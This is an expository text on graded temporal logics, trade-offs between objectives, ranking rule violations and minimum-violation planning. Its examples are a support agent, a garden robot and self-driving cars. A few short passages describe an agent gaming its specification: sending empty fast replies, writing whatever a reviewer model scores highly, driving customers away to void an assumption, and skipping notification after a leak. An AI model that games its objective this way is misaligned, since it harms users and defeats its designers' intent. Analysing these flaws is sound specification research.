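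The difficulty comes from comparing values exactly. Nakagawa and Hasuo give an algorithm that finds a trace whose value is within a chosen margin, say 0.01, of the best possible, even when the objective uses averages. The margin restores the event horizon, because events far enough in the future can't change the value by as much as the margin.

### A ladder of ordinary formulas

Plain LTL can also express degrees of success by using several formulas, such as "an answer within 5 steps", "within 10 steps" and "within 100 steps". Almagor and colleagues proved that for every LTL[F] formula and every set of values, some LTL formula is true of exactly the traces whose value is in that set. The LTL formula may be much longer, but LTL[F] can't distinguish any two traces that plain LTL can't.

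The formulas must still be combined into one objective, and joining them with LTL's own connectives loses the grades. Requiring all three deadlines is the same as requiring an answer within 5 steps, and requiring at least one is the same as requiring an answer within 100. To keep the grades, a designer could weight the three formulas 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and add up the weights of those that are true. An answer within 5 steps then scores 1, a later one within 10 steps scores 0.5, and one after that but within 100 steps scores 0.2. This weighted sum is itself an LTL[F] formula. Elkoussy and Perez use a training reward of the same form, the weighted share of rules obeyed.

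The formulas don't even determine the order of the grades. An answer within 5 steps is also an answer within 10, so the first formula implies the second, but that doesn't make satisfying the first preferable. A company that wants time for fraud checks could use the same three deadlines for refunds and prefer a refund after 8 steps to one after 3.

Once chance is involved, the spacing between grades matters as well. Suppose one policy always answers after 8 steps, and another answers after 1 step in half of all runs and after 20 steps in the other half. Both of the discount factors above put the traces in the same order, with earlier answers better, but they choose different policies:

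| Policy | Expected value, factor 0.9 | Expected value, factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| always after 8 steps | 0.430 | 0.923 |
| after 1 or 20 steps, equally likely | 0.511 | 0.904 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gambles, even though gambling has the longer average wait (10.5 steps). Someone who knew only that sooner is better couldn't tell which policy is right.

A ladder also has a last deadline, and every answer after it gets the same grade, whereas a discounted formula still gives different values to waits of one thousand and two thousand steps. For any positive threshold, an LTL formula with a fixed deadline can describe the traces on which `F_η answer` has a value above that threshold. But *Discounting in LTL* gives a case in which LTL cannot describe the traces above even a single threshold. `G F_η answer` has a value above 0 exactly when the gaps between answers have some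 upper bound, however large. No finite automaton can recognise the traces with this property, so no LTL formula can describe them.

### Learning from graded formulas

Grades can also help an agent learn, because they show which of two failed attempts came closer to success. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) tested this in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, using a version of LTL[F] for finite traces. They turn a formula into a reward monitor, a small program that reads each state and gives the agent a reward. A Boolean monitor rewards the agent only when the trace so far satisfies the formula. The graded monitor keeps running minimums and maximums and gives the formula's current value as the reward at every step.

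In this system, the grades come from the labelling. When the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, `balanced` has value 1 when the pole is upright and falls steadily to 0 as the pole tilts to 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. A second label, `reach_goal`, measures how far the cart has moved towards its goal. The agent's objective combines `G balanced` with weight 4 and `F G reach_goal` with weight 2.

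Adalat and Belardinelli compared the two kinds of monitor with each environment's original hand-written reward in 12 environments. They scored every episode on a separate measure of task completion that the agent didn't see, and averaged over the whole of training, so the figures reflect the speed of learning as well as its result. Some of the average scores were:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Graded monitor |
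|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The graded monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments and lost on Frozen Lake, but in six of the 11 the gain was under three percentage points. The hand-written reward did best in nine environments, sometimes because it used information that the monitors' labels did not include.

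The comparison is probably somewhat biased towards grading. In the cart task, the completion score is the plain average of `balanced` and `reach_goal`, which the graded monitor also uses as labels, so it trains the agent on something close to the test. Even there, its advantage over the Boolean monitor was small (33.3% against 30.9%). The large gains on Acrobot and Pendulum are harder to dismiss, because an agent that gets no credit until it succeeds may rarely succeed by accident.

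On grid worlds, distance to the goal is a natural grade, but straight-line distance ignores walls and can lead the agent into dead ends. Adalat and Belardinelli conclude that the gap between graded and Boolean monitors depends entirely on how well someone can define the measure for the task.

### Who sets the grades

In all these logics, the designer chooses the functions that measure quality. Almagor and colleagues call quality "a rather subjective issue" and leave the functions open. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* also leaves them to the application. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) objects that this makes designers supply their own interpretation of quality, and prefers grades fixed by the logic. Fixed grades would spare the designer of the support agent some work, but a company that loses customers after ten seconds needs a different penalty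 for delay than one that answers by post, and a logic cannot determine the right penalty on its own.

Another option is to infer the numbers from examples. *Automatic Generation of Quality Specifications* infers the constants in formulas with ∇ from sample runs and the satisfaction values those runs should receive. A support manager may find it easier to score twenty chats than to choose a discount factor. But the manager's scores then determine what counts as quality, and a manager who never sees the customers who gave up may score only the chats that ended well.

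Grading speed can also make the agent worse if nothing grades the quality of its answers. Under `F_η answer` with discount factor 0.9, an empty reply after one step scores 0.9 and a correct one after five steps scores 0.59, because the label `answer` is true of both. LTL[F] allows propositions to have values between 0 and 1, and the discounted logic has a similar extension. If a reviewer gives the empty reply 0.2 and the correct one 0.9, the replies score 0.18 and 0.53 after discounting, so the agent does better by taking the extra steps. The reviewer, which may be another language model, then has to grade every answer, and the agent will learn to write whatever the reviewer grades highly.

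## Trade-offs between goods

Suppose the company wants the support agent to answer promptly, `G(request → X answer)`, and to protect privacy, `G ¬leak`. An all-or-nothing policy achieves both goals with probability 0.60 and otherwise achieves neither. A careful policy achieves the privacy goal with probability 1 and the promptness goal with probability 0.55.

| Outcome of the run | All-or-nothing policy | Careful policy |
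|---|---|---|
| both goals | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| privacy only | 0 | 0.45 |
| promptness only | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0.40 | 0 |

The obvious objective is the conjunction, `G(request → X answer) ∧ G ¬leak`. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying it chooses the all-or-nothing policy, which succeeds with probability 0.60, over the careful policy, which succeeds with probability 0.55. But the all-or-nothing policy leaks private data in 40% of runs. Most companies would prefer the careful policy, which is prompt in 5 percentage points fewer runs but leaks in 40 points fewer. This reduction in leaks doesn't count towards the objective because a late answer already makes the conjunction false, whether or not the same run also contains a leak.

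### A utility of 1 or 0

Economists and decision theorists represent preferences by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and assume the agent maximises average utility. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences among gambles have this form exactly when they satisfy a few axioms. Subramani and colleagues apply the theorem to policies by treating each policy as a gamble over the runs it can produce. In this framework, an LTL formula is a utility function that gives each run either 1 or 0.

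Let "both goals" have utility 1, "neither" 0, and "privacy only" a value v from 0 to 1. The all-or-nothing policy then has an expected utility of 0.60 and the careful policy 0.55 + 0.45v, so the careful policy is better whenever v is above 1/9. A formula can only set v to 0 or 1. Setting it to 0 gives the conjunction. Setting it to 1 makes the careful policy better, but then a policy that protects privacy and never answers promptly scores just as well. A single formula therefore cannot specify a rate at which the agent may trade one good for the other.

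### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

A designer can supply the rate from outside, by giving each goal its own formula and maximising a weighted sum of the probabilities:

$$w\cdot P(\text{privacy}) + (1-w)\cdot P(\text{promptness}).$$

The all-or-nothing policy scores 0.60 for every w, and the careful policy scores 0.55 + 0.45w, so the careful policy scores higher when w is above 1/9. This is the same threshold as before, because the sum is an expected utility in which privacy alone is worth w, promptness alone is worth 1 − w, and both together are worth 1. Using this sum assumes that the values of the two goods add up. If a prompt answer is worth little to a customer whose data has leaked, the designer can add a third term for the probability of achieving both, with its own weight.

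Someone who doesn't want to choose weights can still rule out some policies. One policy Pareto dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. A policy that protects privacy with probability 0.90 and answers promptly with probability 0.50 does worse than the careful policy on both goals, so nobody who cares about only these two probabilities has a reason to use it. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If the two original policies are the only ones available, both are on the front, and the front doesn't determine which to use.

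Weighted sums can also miss part of the front. Suppose a compromise policy achieves privacy with probability 0.75 and promptness with probability 0.57. Neither original policy dominates it, but no weight makes it the best of the three. This hardly matters if the agent may choose at random between policies at the start of each run. Choosing the careful policy with probability 3/8 and the all-or-nothing policy with probability 5/8 gives 0.75 for privacy and about 0.58 for promptness, which dominates the compromise.

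### Strict priority

Some goals seem too important to weigh against others. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Asimov's laws of robotics, some of which take absolute precedence over others. Strict priority, or lexicographic order, selects the policies with the highest value for the first goal, then selects from these the ones with the highest value for the second goal, and so on. The support agent uses the careful policy if privacy comes first and the all-or-nothing policy if promptness does.

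A lower-priority goal counts only among policies that tie on the higher one, and exact ties are uncommon when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a careful policy always protects privacy and answers promptly with probability 0.55, while a fast policy protects privacy with probability 0.999 and answers promptly with probability 0.95. If privacy ranks first, the careful policy is chosen, even though it is 40 percentage points less likely to answer promptly and avoids a leak in only one run out of a thousand. Skalse and colleagues' definition also allows a tolerance at each stage. With a tolerance of 0.01 for privacy, both policies pass the first stage, and the fast one is then chosen because it is more likely to answer promptly.

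Strict priority with a tolerance differs from requiring privacy with a probability of at least 0.99, a constraint that needs separate treatment. If the best achievable probability is 0.95, no policy meets that requirement, but strict priority with a tolerance of 0.01 keeps every policy that reaches at least 0.94. With strict priority, the designer therefore doesn't need to know in advance how much privacy is possible.

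Skalse and colleagues also show how an agent can learn under strict priority, using rewards in place of formulas. The agent estimates each action's value separately for each reward. It discards the actions that fall short of the best one on the first reward by more than a set tolerance, then does the same with the remaining actions on the second reward. Under standard conditions, this method finds a policy that is optimal under strict priority, provided the tolerance is above 0 but below the smallest difference between the true values of two actions. Designers generally can't know that difference beforehand. With a larger tolerance, the eventual loss on each of the top two rewards is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times the tolerance for a discount factor of 0.99. The method also doesn't guarantee safety during learning.

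### No score for some strict priorities

A large enough weight can give the same result as strict priority when there are finitely many policies. Among the three policies with privacy probabilities of 0.60, 1 and 0.999, any weight on privacy above about 0.9975 selects the careful policy, whose probability is 1. But an agent that can randomise has infinitely many policies, and Subramani and colleagues prove (Proposition 3.10) that some strict-priority orderings then cannot be represented by any real-valued score.

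The proof uses only two choices. In the support desk example, the agent first uses a secure channel with probability a, and otherwise an insecure one that leaks. It then answers promptly with probability b, and otherwise late. Privacy comes first, so a policy with a larger a is always better, and b matters only between policies with the same a. Now suppose some score ranked all these policies correctly.

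1. For any fixed a, the policy with b = 1 must score higher than the policy with b = 0. The scores of the policies with that a therefore span an interval of positive length.
2. Every policy with a larger a must score higher than every policy with a smaller a, so the intervals for different values of a can't overlap.
3. Every interval of positive length contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each value of a would have a fraction of its own.
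4. This is impossible, because the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the real numbers between 0 and 1 can't. There are too many values of a.

Satisfaction probabilities and expected rewards are both scores, so no LTL formula or reward function gives this ranking. The result matters less in practice, because it depends on arbitrarily fine differences in a. If both probabilities could only be multiples of 0.01, the score 101a + b would rank every policy correctly.

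Whether anyone should want such a ranking is also debatable. Strict priority violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom of continuity. Suppose the choice is between a certain answer that is private but late and a gamble that usually gives a private, prompt answer but sometimes gives a leak. Continuity requires the gamble to be better once the chance of a leak is small enough, but under strict priority it is worse even if that chance is one in a billion. People who run support desks do accept small risks of a leak, since they would otherwise close the desks. Subramani and colleagues say that if preferences ought to satisfy continuity and a second axiom, independence, one may wonder whether objectives beyond expected utility offer much.

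Some languages apply strict priority to traces but not to policies. Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, add two operators to LTL on finite traces. Ordered disjunction means "this if possible, otherwise that", and prioritised conjunction makes one such preference more important than another. A company could use them to require, as its more important preference, that customer data stay in-house or otherwise go only to the courier. Its less important preference could be an answer at the next step, or otherwise a later one. This gives four ranks, to which Li and colleagues assign dissatisfaction scores:

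| Rank | Data | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in-house | next step | 0.2 |
| 2 | in-house | later | 0.4 |
| 3 | courier only | next step | 0.6 |
| 4 | courier only | later | 0.8 |

A trace that fits none of the ranks scores 1, and the agent minimises the expected score. A policy that always keeps data in-house and answers late has an expected score of 0.4. A policy that always answers at the next step but sends data to the courier in 40% of runs has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the agent prefers it. The agent would accept any chance below 50% of sharing data to answer at the next step, even though keeping data in-house has priority in every comparison of two traces.

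### Goods with no common measure

Weighted sums and strict priority rank every pair of policies, even if only as a tie, but a company may be unable to rank some pairs. Suppose it can't say whether a late private answer is better or worse than a prompt answer that reveals the customer's postcode to a stranger. The two answers aren't necessarily equally good. If they were, delivering the late answer one minute sooner would make it the better one, and the company may still be unable to say which is better. Promptness and privacy are then incommensurable for this company. No utility function can represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Subramani and colleagues' comparison of formalisms doesn't cover this case either, since it requires each objective to rank all policies.

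Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, illustrate incommensurability with the quality of an apple and that of a banana. They add that a ranking may also have gaps because an agent has to act before it knows all of its user's preferences, for instance after losing contact with a server. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) treat the subject more fully in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*. They start from a partial order, which is a ranking that may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and derive a ranking of policies from it.

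In the support desk example, "both goals" is the best outcome, "neither" is the worst, and "privacy only" and "promptness only" are unranked relative to each other. Rahmani and colleagues compare policies in three ways taken from the theory of stochastic orders. Each one compares the probabilities of certain sets of outcomes, and one policy beats another if it does at least as well on every set and better on at least one.

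- The weak order takes, for each outcome, the set of outcomes at least as good as it. Here that means comparing the probabilities of both goals, of privacy and of promptness.
- The weak* order takes, for each outcome, everything except that outcome and the outcomes worse than it. Here that means comparing the probabilities of privacy, of promptness and of at least one goal.
- The strong order takes every set that contains, along with any outcome, all the outcomes better than it. Here that means comparing all four probabilities.

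None of these orders ranks the all-or-nothing policy against the careful one. The orders can also contradict each other, as in this example from Rahmani and colleagues, with the outcomes renamed. A steady policy achieves privacy alone with probability 0.5, promptness alone with 0.3, and neither with 0.2. A bold policy achieves both with probability 0.3, privacy alone with 0.2, and neither with 0.5.

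| Probability of | Steady policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| both goals | 0 | 0.3 |
| privacy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| promptness | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| at least one goal | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The bold policy is better under the weak order because it sometimes achieves both goals, but the steady policy is better under the weak* order because it misses both goals less often. The strong order leaves them unranked. The three orders would agree if the company could rank every pair of outcomes. Since it can't, it must also decide how to compare gambles over outcomes.

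### The preference automaton

To plan with such preferences, Rahmani and colleagues build a preference automaton from a list of LTL formulas on finite traces and a partial order on the list. They first build an ordinary automaton for each formula and run them side by side. The combined state at the end of a trace determines which formulas the trace satisfies, and they keep only the most preferred of these. They then group the states that have the same most preferred formulas and draw arrows from worse groups to better ones. The resulting graph replaces the accepting states of an ordinary automaton.

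The rule for comparing traces can oddly rank a trace that achieves one good above a trace that achieves two. One trace is at least as good as another if each of its most preferred formulas is at least as good as some most preferred formula of the other trace. Suppose the designer lists only privacy, promptness and "neither", with the first two unranked against each other. A trace that achieves both has two most preferred formulas, privacy and promptness. A trace that achieves only privacy has one, which also appears in the other trace, so the privacy-only trace is at least as good as the trace with both. The reverse is false, because promptness is not at least as good as privacy. Privacy alone is therefore strictly better than privacy with promptness. The designer can prevent this by listing the conjunction as a separate formula and ranking it at the top.

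The planner then combines the automaton with the MDP. For each set in the chosen stochastic order, it uses the probability that the run ends in that set as an objective. Rahmani and colleagues prove that if a policy is Pareto optimal for these objectives, no other policy beats it under the stochastic order. The method requires every run to end, so it doesn't cover goals such as `G F answer`.

### A robot in a garden

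Their case study concerns a robot bee that pollinates the flowers in a garden owned by a man named Bob. The battery lasts 12 steps. The robot can't pollinate in the rain, and it has to hide whenever a roaming bird is in the same cell. Bob's best outcome is that the robot pollinates tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower. His worst is that it pollinates nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids. In between are two outcomes that he doesn't rank against each other. One is "tulips only", which in LTL, with t, d and o for the three flowers, is

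`(¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ G(¬d ∧ ¬o))`.

The other is "two kinds, tulips not first".

The combined model had 36,649 states. Computing a whole Pareto front is generally infeasible, so Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each stochastic order and maximised the weighted sum for each set. As the theory predicts, no policy found for an order beat another under that order. The policies differed widely, however. These are four of those for the weak order, with the weights on its three objectives:

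| Weight on best outcome | Weight on best or two kinds | Weight on best or tulips only | Best outcome | Two kinds, tulips not first | Tulips only | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | 0.541 | 0.318 | 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.428 | 0.223 | 0.349 | 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.213 | 0.395 | 0.392 | 24.0% | 6.7% | 68.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.742 | 0.208 | 0.050 | 24.0% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 2.1% |

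Even a weight of 0.742 on the best outcome doesn't raise its probability above 24%, because reaching it takes at least 12 steps, which uses the robot's whole battery and leaves no time to wait for the bird or the rain. In the third row, the two middle outcomes have nearly equal weights, yet the one in which the robot pollinates only tulips occurs ten times as often as the other. The tulips are 7 steps away, and after pollinating them the robot can still try for the best outcome, which it can't do if it starts with another flower.

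Each set of weights also compares two outcomes that Bob declined to compare. In the weak order, the second weight is the utility of "two kinds, tulips not first" and the third is the utility of "tulips only". With the weights in the first row, "two kinds, tulips not first" is therefore better, by 0.541 to 0.318. With those in the second row, "tulips only" is better, and with equal weights the two are equally good. The partial order removes policies that are worse by Bob's own standards, but the robot has to follow one policy, and choosing it by weights brings back the rate of exchange.

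That choice can be sensitive to the environment. In a second version of the garden, the robot moves in the intended direction only 70% of the time. With equal weights, the results were:

| Movement and order | Best outcome | Two kinds, tulips not first | Tulips only | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reliable, any of the three orders | 24.1% | 5.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| unreliable, weak order | 0.8% | 82.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
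| unreliable, strong order | 0.2% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| unreliable, weak* order | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

Unreliable movement makes tulips much harder to reach, so the robot switches to the other flowers. The results differ between the orders because equal weights imply different utilities under each one. If the best outcome is worth 1, each middle outcome is worth 1/3 under the weak order, 1/2 under the strong order and 2/3 under the weak* order. The robot has less reason to attempt the best outcome when the middle outcomes are worth more.

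### After the designer has decided

A designer who has already settled the trade-off may need none of this. If the company decides that late answers are acceptable and leaks are not, it can write

`G ¬leak ∧ G(request → F answer)`

and treat every trace that satisfies it as good enough. A fixed formula also has advantages over weights. A manager can read it and object to it, and a filter on tool calls can enforce its safety part. And when the environment changes, the agent's policy may change but the definition of an acceptable run does not.

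However, the formula doesn't include the reasons for the decision. Two companies might write the same formula accepting late answers, one because privacy has strict priority and the other because its customers happen to be patient. If customers became impatient, only the second company would want to revise it, but nobody could tell this from the formula. Subramani and colleagues similarly point out that dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones discards all information about the order within each class.

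The missing order matters most when the agent cannot reach any acceptable outcome. Suppose an outage prevents the agent from answering anyone today, and the objective is still the conjunction of promptness and privacy. Once a customer has written in, every policy has probability 0 of satisfying the objective, including one that sends the whole customer database to a stranger. The company could add `G ¬leak` as a second formula for such days, but it would have to specify, outside LTL, when the agent should fall back on it.

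## Ranking violations

`G ¬leak` is false whether the support agent leaks a customer's data once or a thousand times. After the first leak, however, the company still wants the agent to avoid further leaks and to inform the customer. The second part of "Do not leak; if you leak, notify" is a contrary-to-duty rule, which is a rule about what to do after breaking another rule.

Combining the ban on leaks and the duty to notify after a leak in one formula loses one of the two requirements. The conjunction `G ¬leak ∧ G(leak → F notify)` is equivalent to `G ¬leak`, because a trace without leaks automatically satisfies the second part. Once a leak occurs, the formula is already false, so an agent with this objective has no reason to notify anyone. The disjunction `G ¬leak ∨ G(leak → F notify)` is equivalent to `G(leak → F notify)`, so a leak followed by a notice satisfies it just as well as no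 leak.

Several formulas together can distinguish the cases. `G ¬leak` holds on traces without leaks, `F leak ∧ G(leak → F notify)` holds on traces with at least one leak where a notice follows every leak, and `F(leak ∧ G ¬notify)` holds on traces where some leak is never followed by a notice. Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three. Whether this is enough to express a real set of rules has been disputed.

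### The Privacy Act dispute

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that LTL might not be suitable for modelling real-life norms. The argument uses a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

- Collecting personal information is illegal without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
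- Collecting medical information is illegal unless the collector has permission to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses having collected it illegally. But the organisation never had permission to collect the personal information, so collecting the medical information was also illegal, and nothing excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed.

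A court order therefore lifts the prohibition on collecting the data, while destroying the data later makes amends for breaching that prohibition. Governatori stresses that the duty to destroy must depend on a breach and not merely on collection. Otherwise an organisation that collected data under a court order would have to destroy it too.

Governatori translates the Act into four formulas, which are as follows with more readable names for the propositions:

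1. `¬order → (G ¬personal ∨ F(personal ∧ F destroy))`: without a court order, either never collect personal information or destroy it afterwards.
2. `order → F personal`: a court order permits the collection of personal information.
3. `G ¬personal → G ¬medical`: if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information.
4. `F personal → F medical`: if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information.

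In the example, `personal` and `medical` are true at step 1, `destroy` is true at step 2, and there is never a court order. Formula 1 is true because the destruction follows the collection, and formula 2 is true because there is no court order. Formula 3 is true because the organisation collected personal information, which makes `G ¬personal` false. Formula 4 is true because both kinds of collection occur. The trace satisfies all four formulas, although the lawyers considered the conduct illegal.

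Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. Formulas 2 and 4 treat "permitted" as "will eventually happen", but people often don't do what they are permitted to do. Formula 3 has a similar flaw, since it stops restricting medical information as soon as anyone collects personal information, legally or not. They propose three formulas that sort traces directly:

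- Fully compliant: `G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))`
- Weakly compliant: `F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)`
- Violating: `F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))`

Governatori's example is now violating, because `medical` is true at step 1 without an order. Some other traces show that the original translation can also be too strict:

| Trace | Under the Act | Governatori's four formulas | Alechina and colleagues' class |
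|---|---|---|---|
| no order; both kinds collected, personal information then destroyed | illegal | all true | violating |
| no order; only personal information collected, then destroyed | excused | formula 4 false | weakly compliant |
| no order; only personal information collected, never destroyed | illegal | formulas 1 and 4 false | violating |
| order throughout; nothing collected | legal | formula 2 false | fully compliant |

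An organisation in the second row could satisfy all four of Governatori's formulas by illegally collecting medical information as well.

Governatori had already conceded that the example defeats one translation and not LTL itself, and had anticipated the objection to F. The choice of F follows from a common assumption in the logic of norms, that an act is permitted if it isn't forbidden. If `G ¬personal` represents the prohibition, then its negation, `F personal`, represents the permission. Governatori also considers it useless to work out which traces are legal and then write formulas to match, because people have already done all the legal reasoning by then.

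This last objection has some force. The Act makes medical collection depend on a permission, and Alechina and colleagues replace that permission with its only ground, a court order. If an amendment added consent as another ground, someone would have to work out the consequences and change all three formulas. Using a proposition `may_collect` would confine the change to the labelling function, but it would also put the legal reasoning there. This is a smaller problem for an agent's objective than for a theory of law, since the objective only needs the right sets of traces, and LTL can describe them.

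The three formulas sort traces into classes, but LTL doesn't rank those classes. Only the names "fully compliant" and "weakly compliant" indicate which is better. When chance affects the outcome, the designer also has to decide how much better. Suppose the company assigns 1 to a run without leaks, v to a run with leaks that are all followed by a notice, and 0 to any other run. One policy avoids leaks in 90% of runs and never notifies anyone in the rest. Another avoids leaks in 85% of runs and gives notice of every leak in the rest. The second is better if v is above 1/3. But if v is close to 1, the agent has little reason to avoid a leak that it can report.

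The classes are also coarse, so a thousand leaks followed by one notice fall into the same class as one leak followed by one notice. The designer can add a class for traces with at most one leak, `G(leak → X G ¬leak)`, and others for at most two, three and so on, but the list must be finite.

### Five truth values

Tabuada and Neider build an order of preference into the logic itself. Their robust LTL uses the same formulas as LTL but gives them five truth values, one for "true" and four for different degrees of "false". For `G ¬leak`, from best to worst, the values are:

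| Value | Leaks on the trace | Strongest of the four LTL formulas that holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | none | `G ¬leak` |
| 0111 | at least one, but finitely many | `F G ¬leak` |
| 0011 | infinitely many, with infinitely many clean steps | `G F ¬leak` |
| 0001 | at all but finitely many steps, with at least one clean step | `F ¬leak` |
| 0000 | at every step | none |

The four digits record whether each of the four formulas is true, in the order of the table.

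The designer doesn't have to supply any weights. Tabuada and Neider derive the five cases by interpreting "always" in terms of how often something holds, regardless of order. If a trace has finitely many leaks, its steps can be rearranged to put all the leaks at the start. A formula built only from G and F can't distinguish one leak at the start from a thousand, so all such traces get the same value.

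Robust LTL is meant to repair specifications of the form "assumption implies guarantee", which in LTL are true whenever the assumption fails. In robust LTL, an implication is fully true if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's. Otherwise, the implication has the guarantee's value.

Suppose the company assumes that the database is always up and requires the agent never to make an error, `G up → G ¬error`. If the database fails three times, the assumption has the value 0111. The agent may then make errors but must eventually stop. If it keeps making errors forever, with correct steps in between, the implication has the value 0011.

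This limits the damage from a broken assumption but doesn't make the response proportionate, since three database failures are enough to permit a million errors. The agent can also gain by breaking the assumption itself. Under `G F request → G F answer`, an agent that drives its customers away after the first request reduces the assumption's value to 0001. A single answer then makes the implication fully true.

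The fairness conditions from earlier also rank violations of `G(request → F answer)`. When the formula is false, its value is 0111 if strong fairness holds and 0011 if only weak fairness holds. An agent that ignores a customer who writes once therefore ranks above one that ignores a customer who writes at every other step.

Robust LTL defines no new sets of traces, because for each formula and each value, some ordinary LTL formula is true of exactly the traces with at least that value. It saves the designer from writing and ranking those formulas by hand. The added computation is moderate in theory. For a formula with k subformulas, the standard automaton has on the order of k·2ᵏ states under LTL and k·5ᵏ under robust LTL. With ten subformulas, these bounds are about 10,000 and 98 million.

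For the support desk, the five values don't capture the distinctions that matter most. `G ¬leak` has the value 0111 whether there is one leak or a thousand. If the agent leaks once, the conjunction `G ¬leak ∧ G(leak → F notify)` also has the value 0111 whether or not a notice follows, because "and" takes the lower of the two values. Every real service closes eventually, and a trace that continues with empty steps after the closure never has a value between 0000 and 0111, so these intermediate values only distinguish services that run forever.

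*Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2018) combines the five values with a bound on waiting times. With a bound of k steps, its version of `G F answer` distinguishes services where the wait for an answer never exceeds k, services where the wait stays within k only from some point on, services that never stop answering but keep exceeding k, and services that answer at least once but eventually stop. Checking and synthesis have the same complexity classes as for LTL. But a service with one slow answer still gets the same grade as a service with a thousand slow answers.

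### The least bad plan

Distinguishing one leak from a thousand requires counting them. Researchers on self-driving cars use counts and other measures of violations because traffic often makes it impossible to obey every rule. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour et al., 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian who steps into the car's lane. The car can't stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed without a collision, so it should slow down or leave the lane.

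Minimum-violation planning handles such cases by giving each rule a violation score, ranking the rules by priority, and searching for the plan with the lowest violation scores, taking priority into account. A car that crosses the lane divider by at most one metre might score 1 on "stay in lane". The score can be a maximum, a sum or an integral over time, and it can add up the violations against different people. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues require a complete ranking, with ties allowed. Their controller first tries to satisfy all the rules. If it can't, it relaxes them in order of priority while keeping the violations as small as possible. The same method can test a recorded drive, which fails if the controller can find an alternative with less serious violations.

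Now suppose an outage at the support desk makes some late answers unavoidable. The company ranks privacy first, notices second and promptness third, and 40 customers write in. The agent has four plans:

| Plan | Customers whose data leaks | Affected customers not notified | Late answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask everyone to wait | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| use a faulty backup, report the leak | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| use a faulty backup, stay silent | 1 | 1 | 5 |
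| post the customer database online | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

All four plans violate the conjunction of promptness and privacy, so it can't help the agent choose. With strict priority, the plans are in order from best to worst. If the agent has already used the backup, the first plan is no longer available, and the best remaining plan is to report the leak. The contrary-to-duty rule needs no special treatment, because the agent still compares violations after the first one.

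In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) measure violations by how far a car's path falls short of a formula in signal temporal logic. They found the standard margin inadequate because it records only the worst moment. Two cars that cross the lane boundary by the same distance get the same margin, even if one returns to its lane and the other doesn't. Their measure therefore adds the duration of a violation to its size.

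Under strict priority, a negligible difference on an important rule can also determine which policy is chosen, as in the earlier example of the careful and fast policies. Halder and colleagues therefore sort the violations of each rule into a few levels, which also lets them combine all the rules into one number.

In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority, followed by making progress and staying in the lane. Collisions have levels 0 and 1, lack of progress has levels 0 to 6, and leaving the lane has levels 0 to 3. The total score is

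$$32\cdot\text{collision} + 4\cdot\text{lack of progress} + \text{lane}.$$

The two lower-priority rules can add at most 27 points, so they can never outweigh a collision.

| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| passes, doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| passes and gets furthest, doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
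| stays in the lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Using progress levels can change the ranking. The third row's path gets slightly further than the second's, so it would rank higher under exact strict priority. But both have the same progress level, so their ranking depends on the lane.

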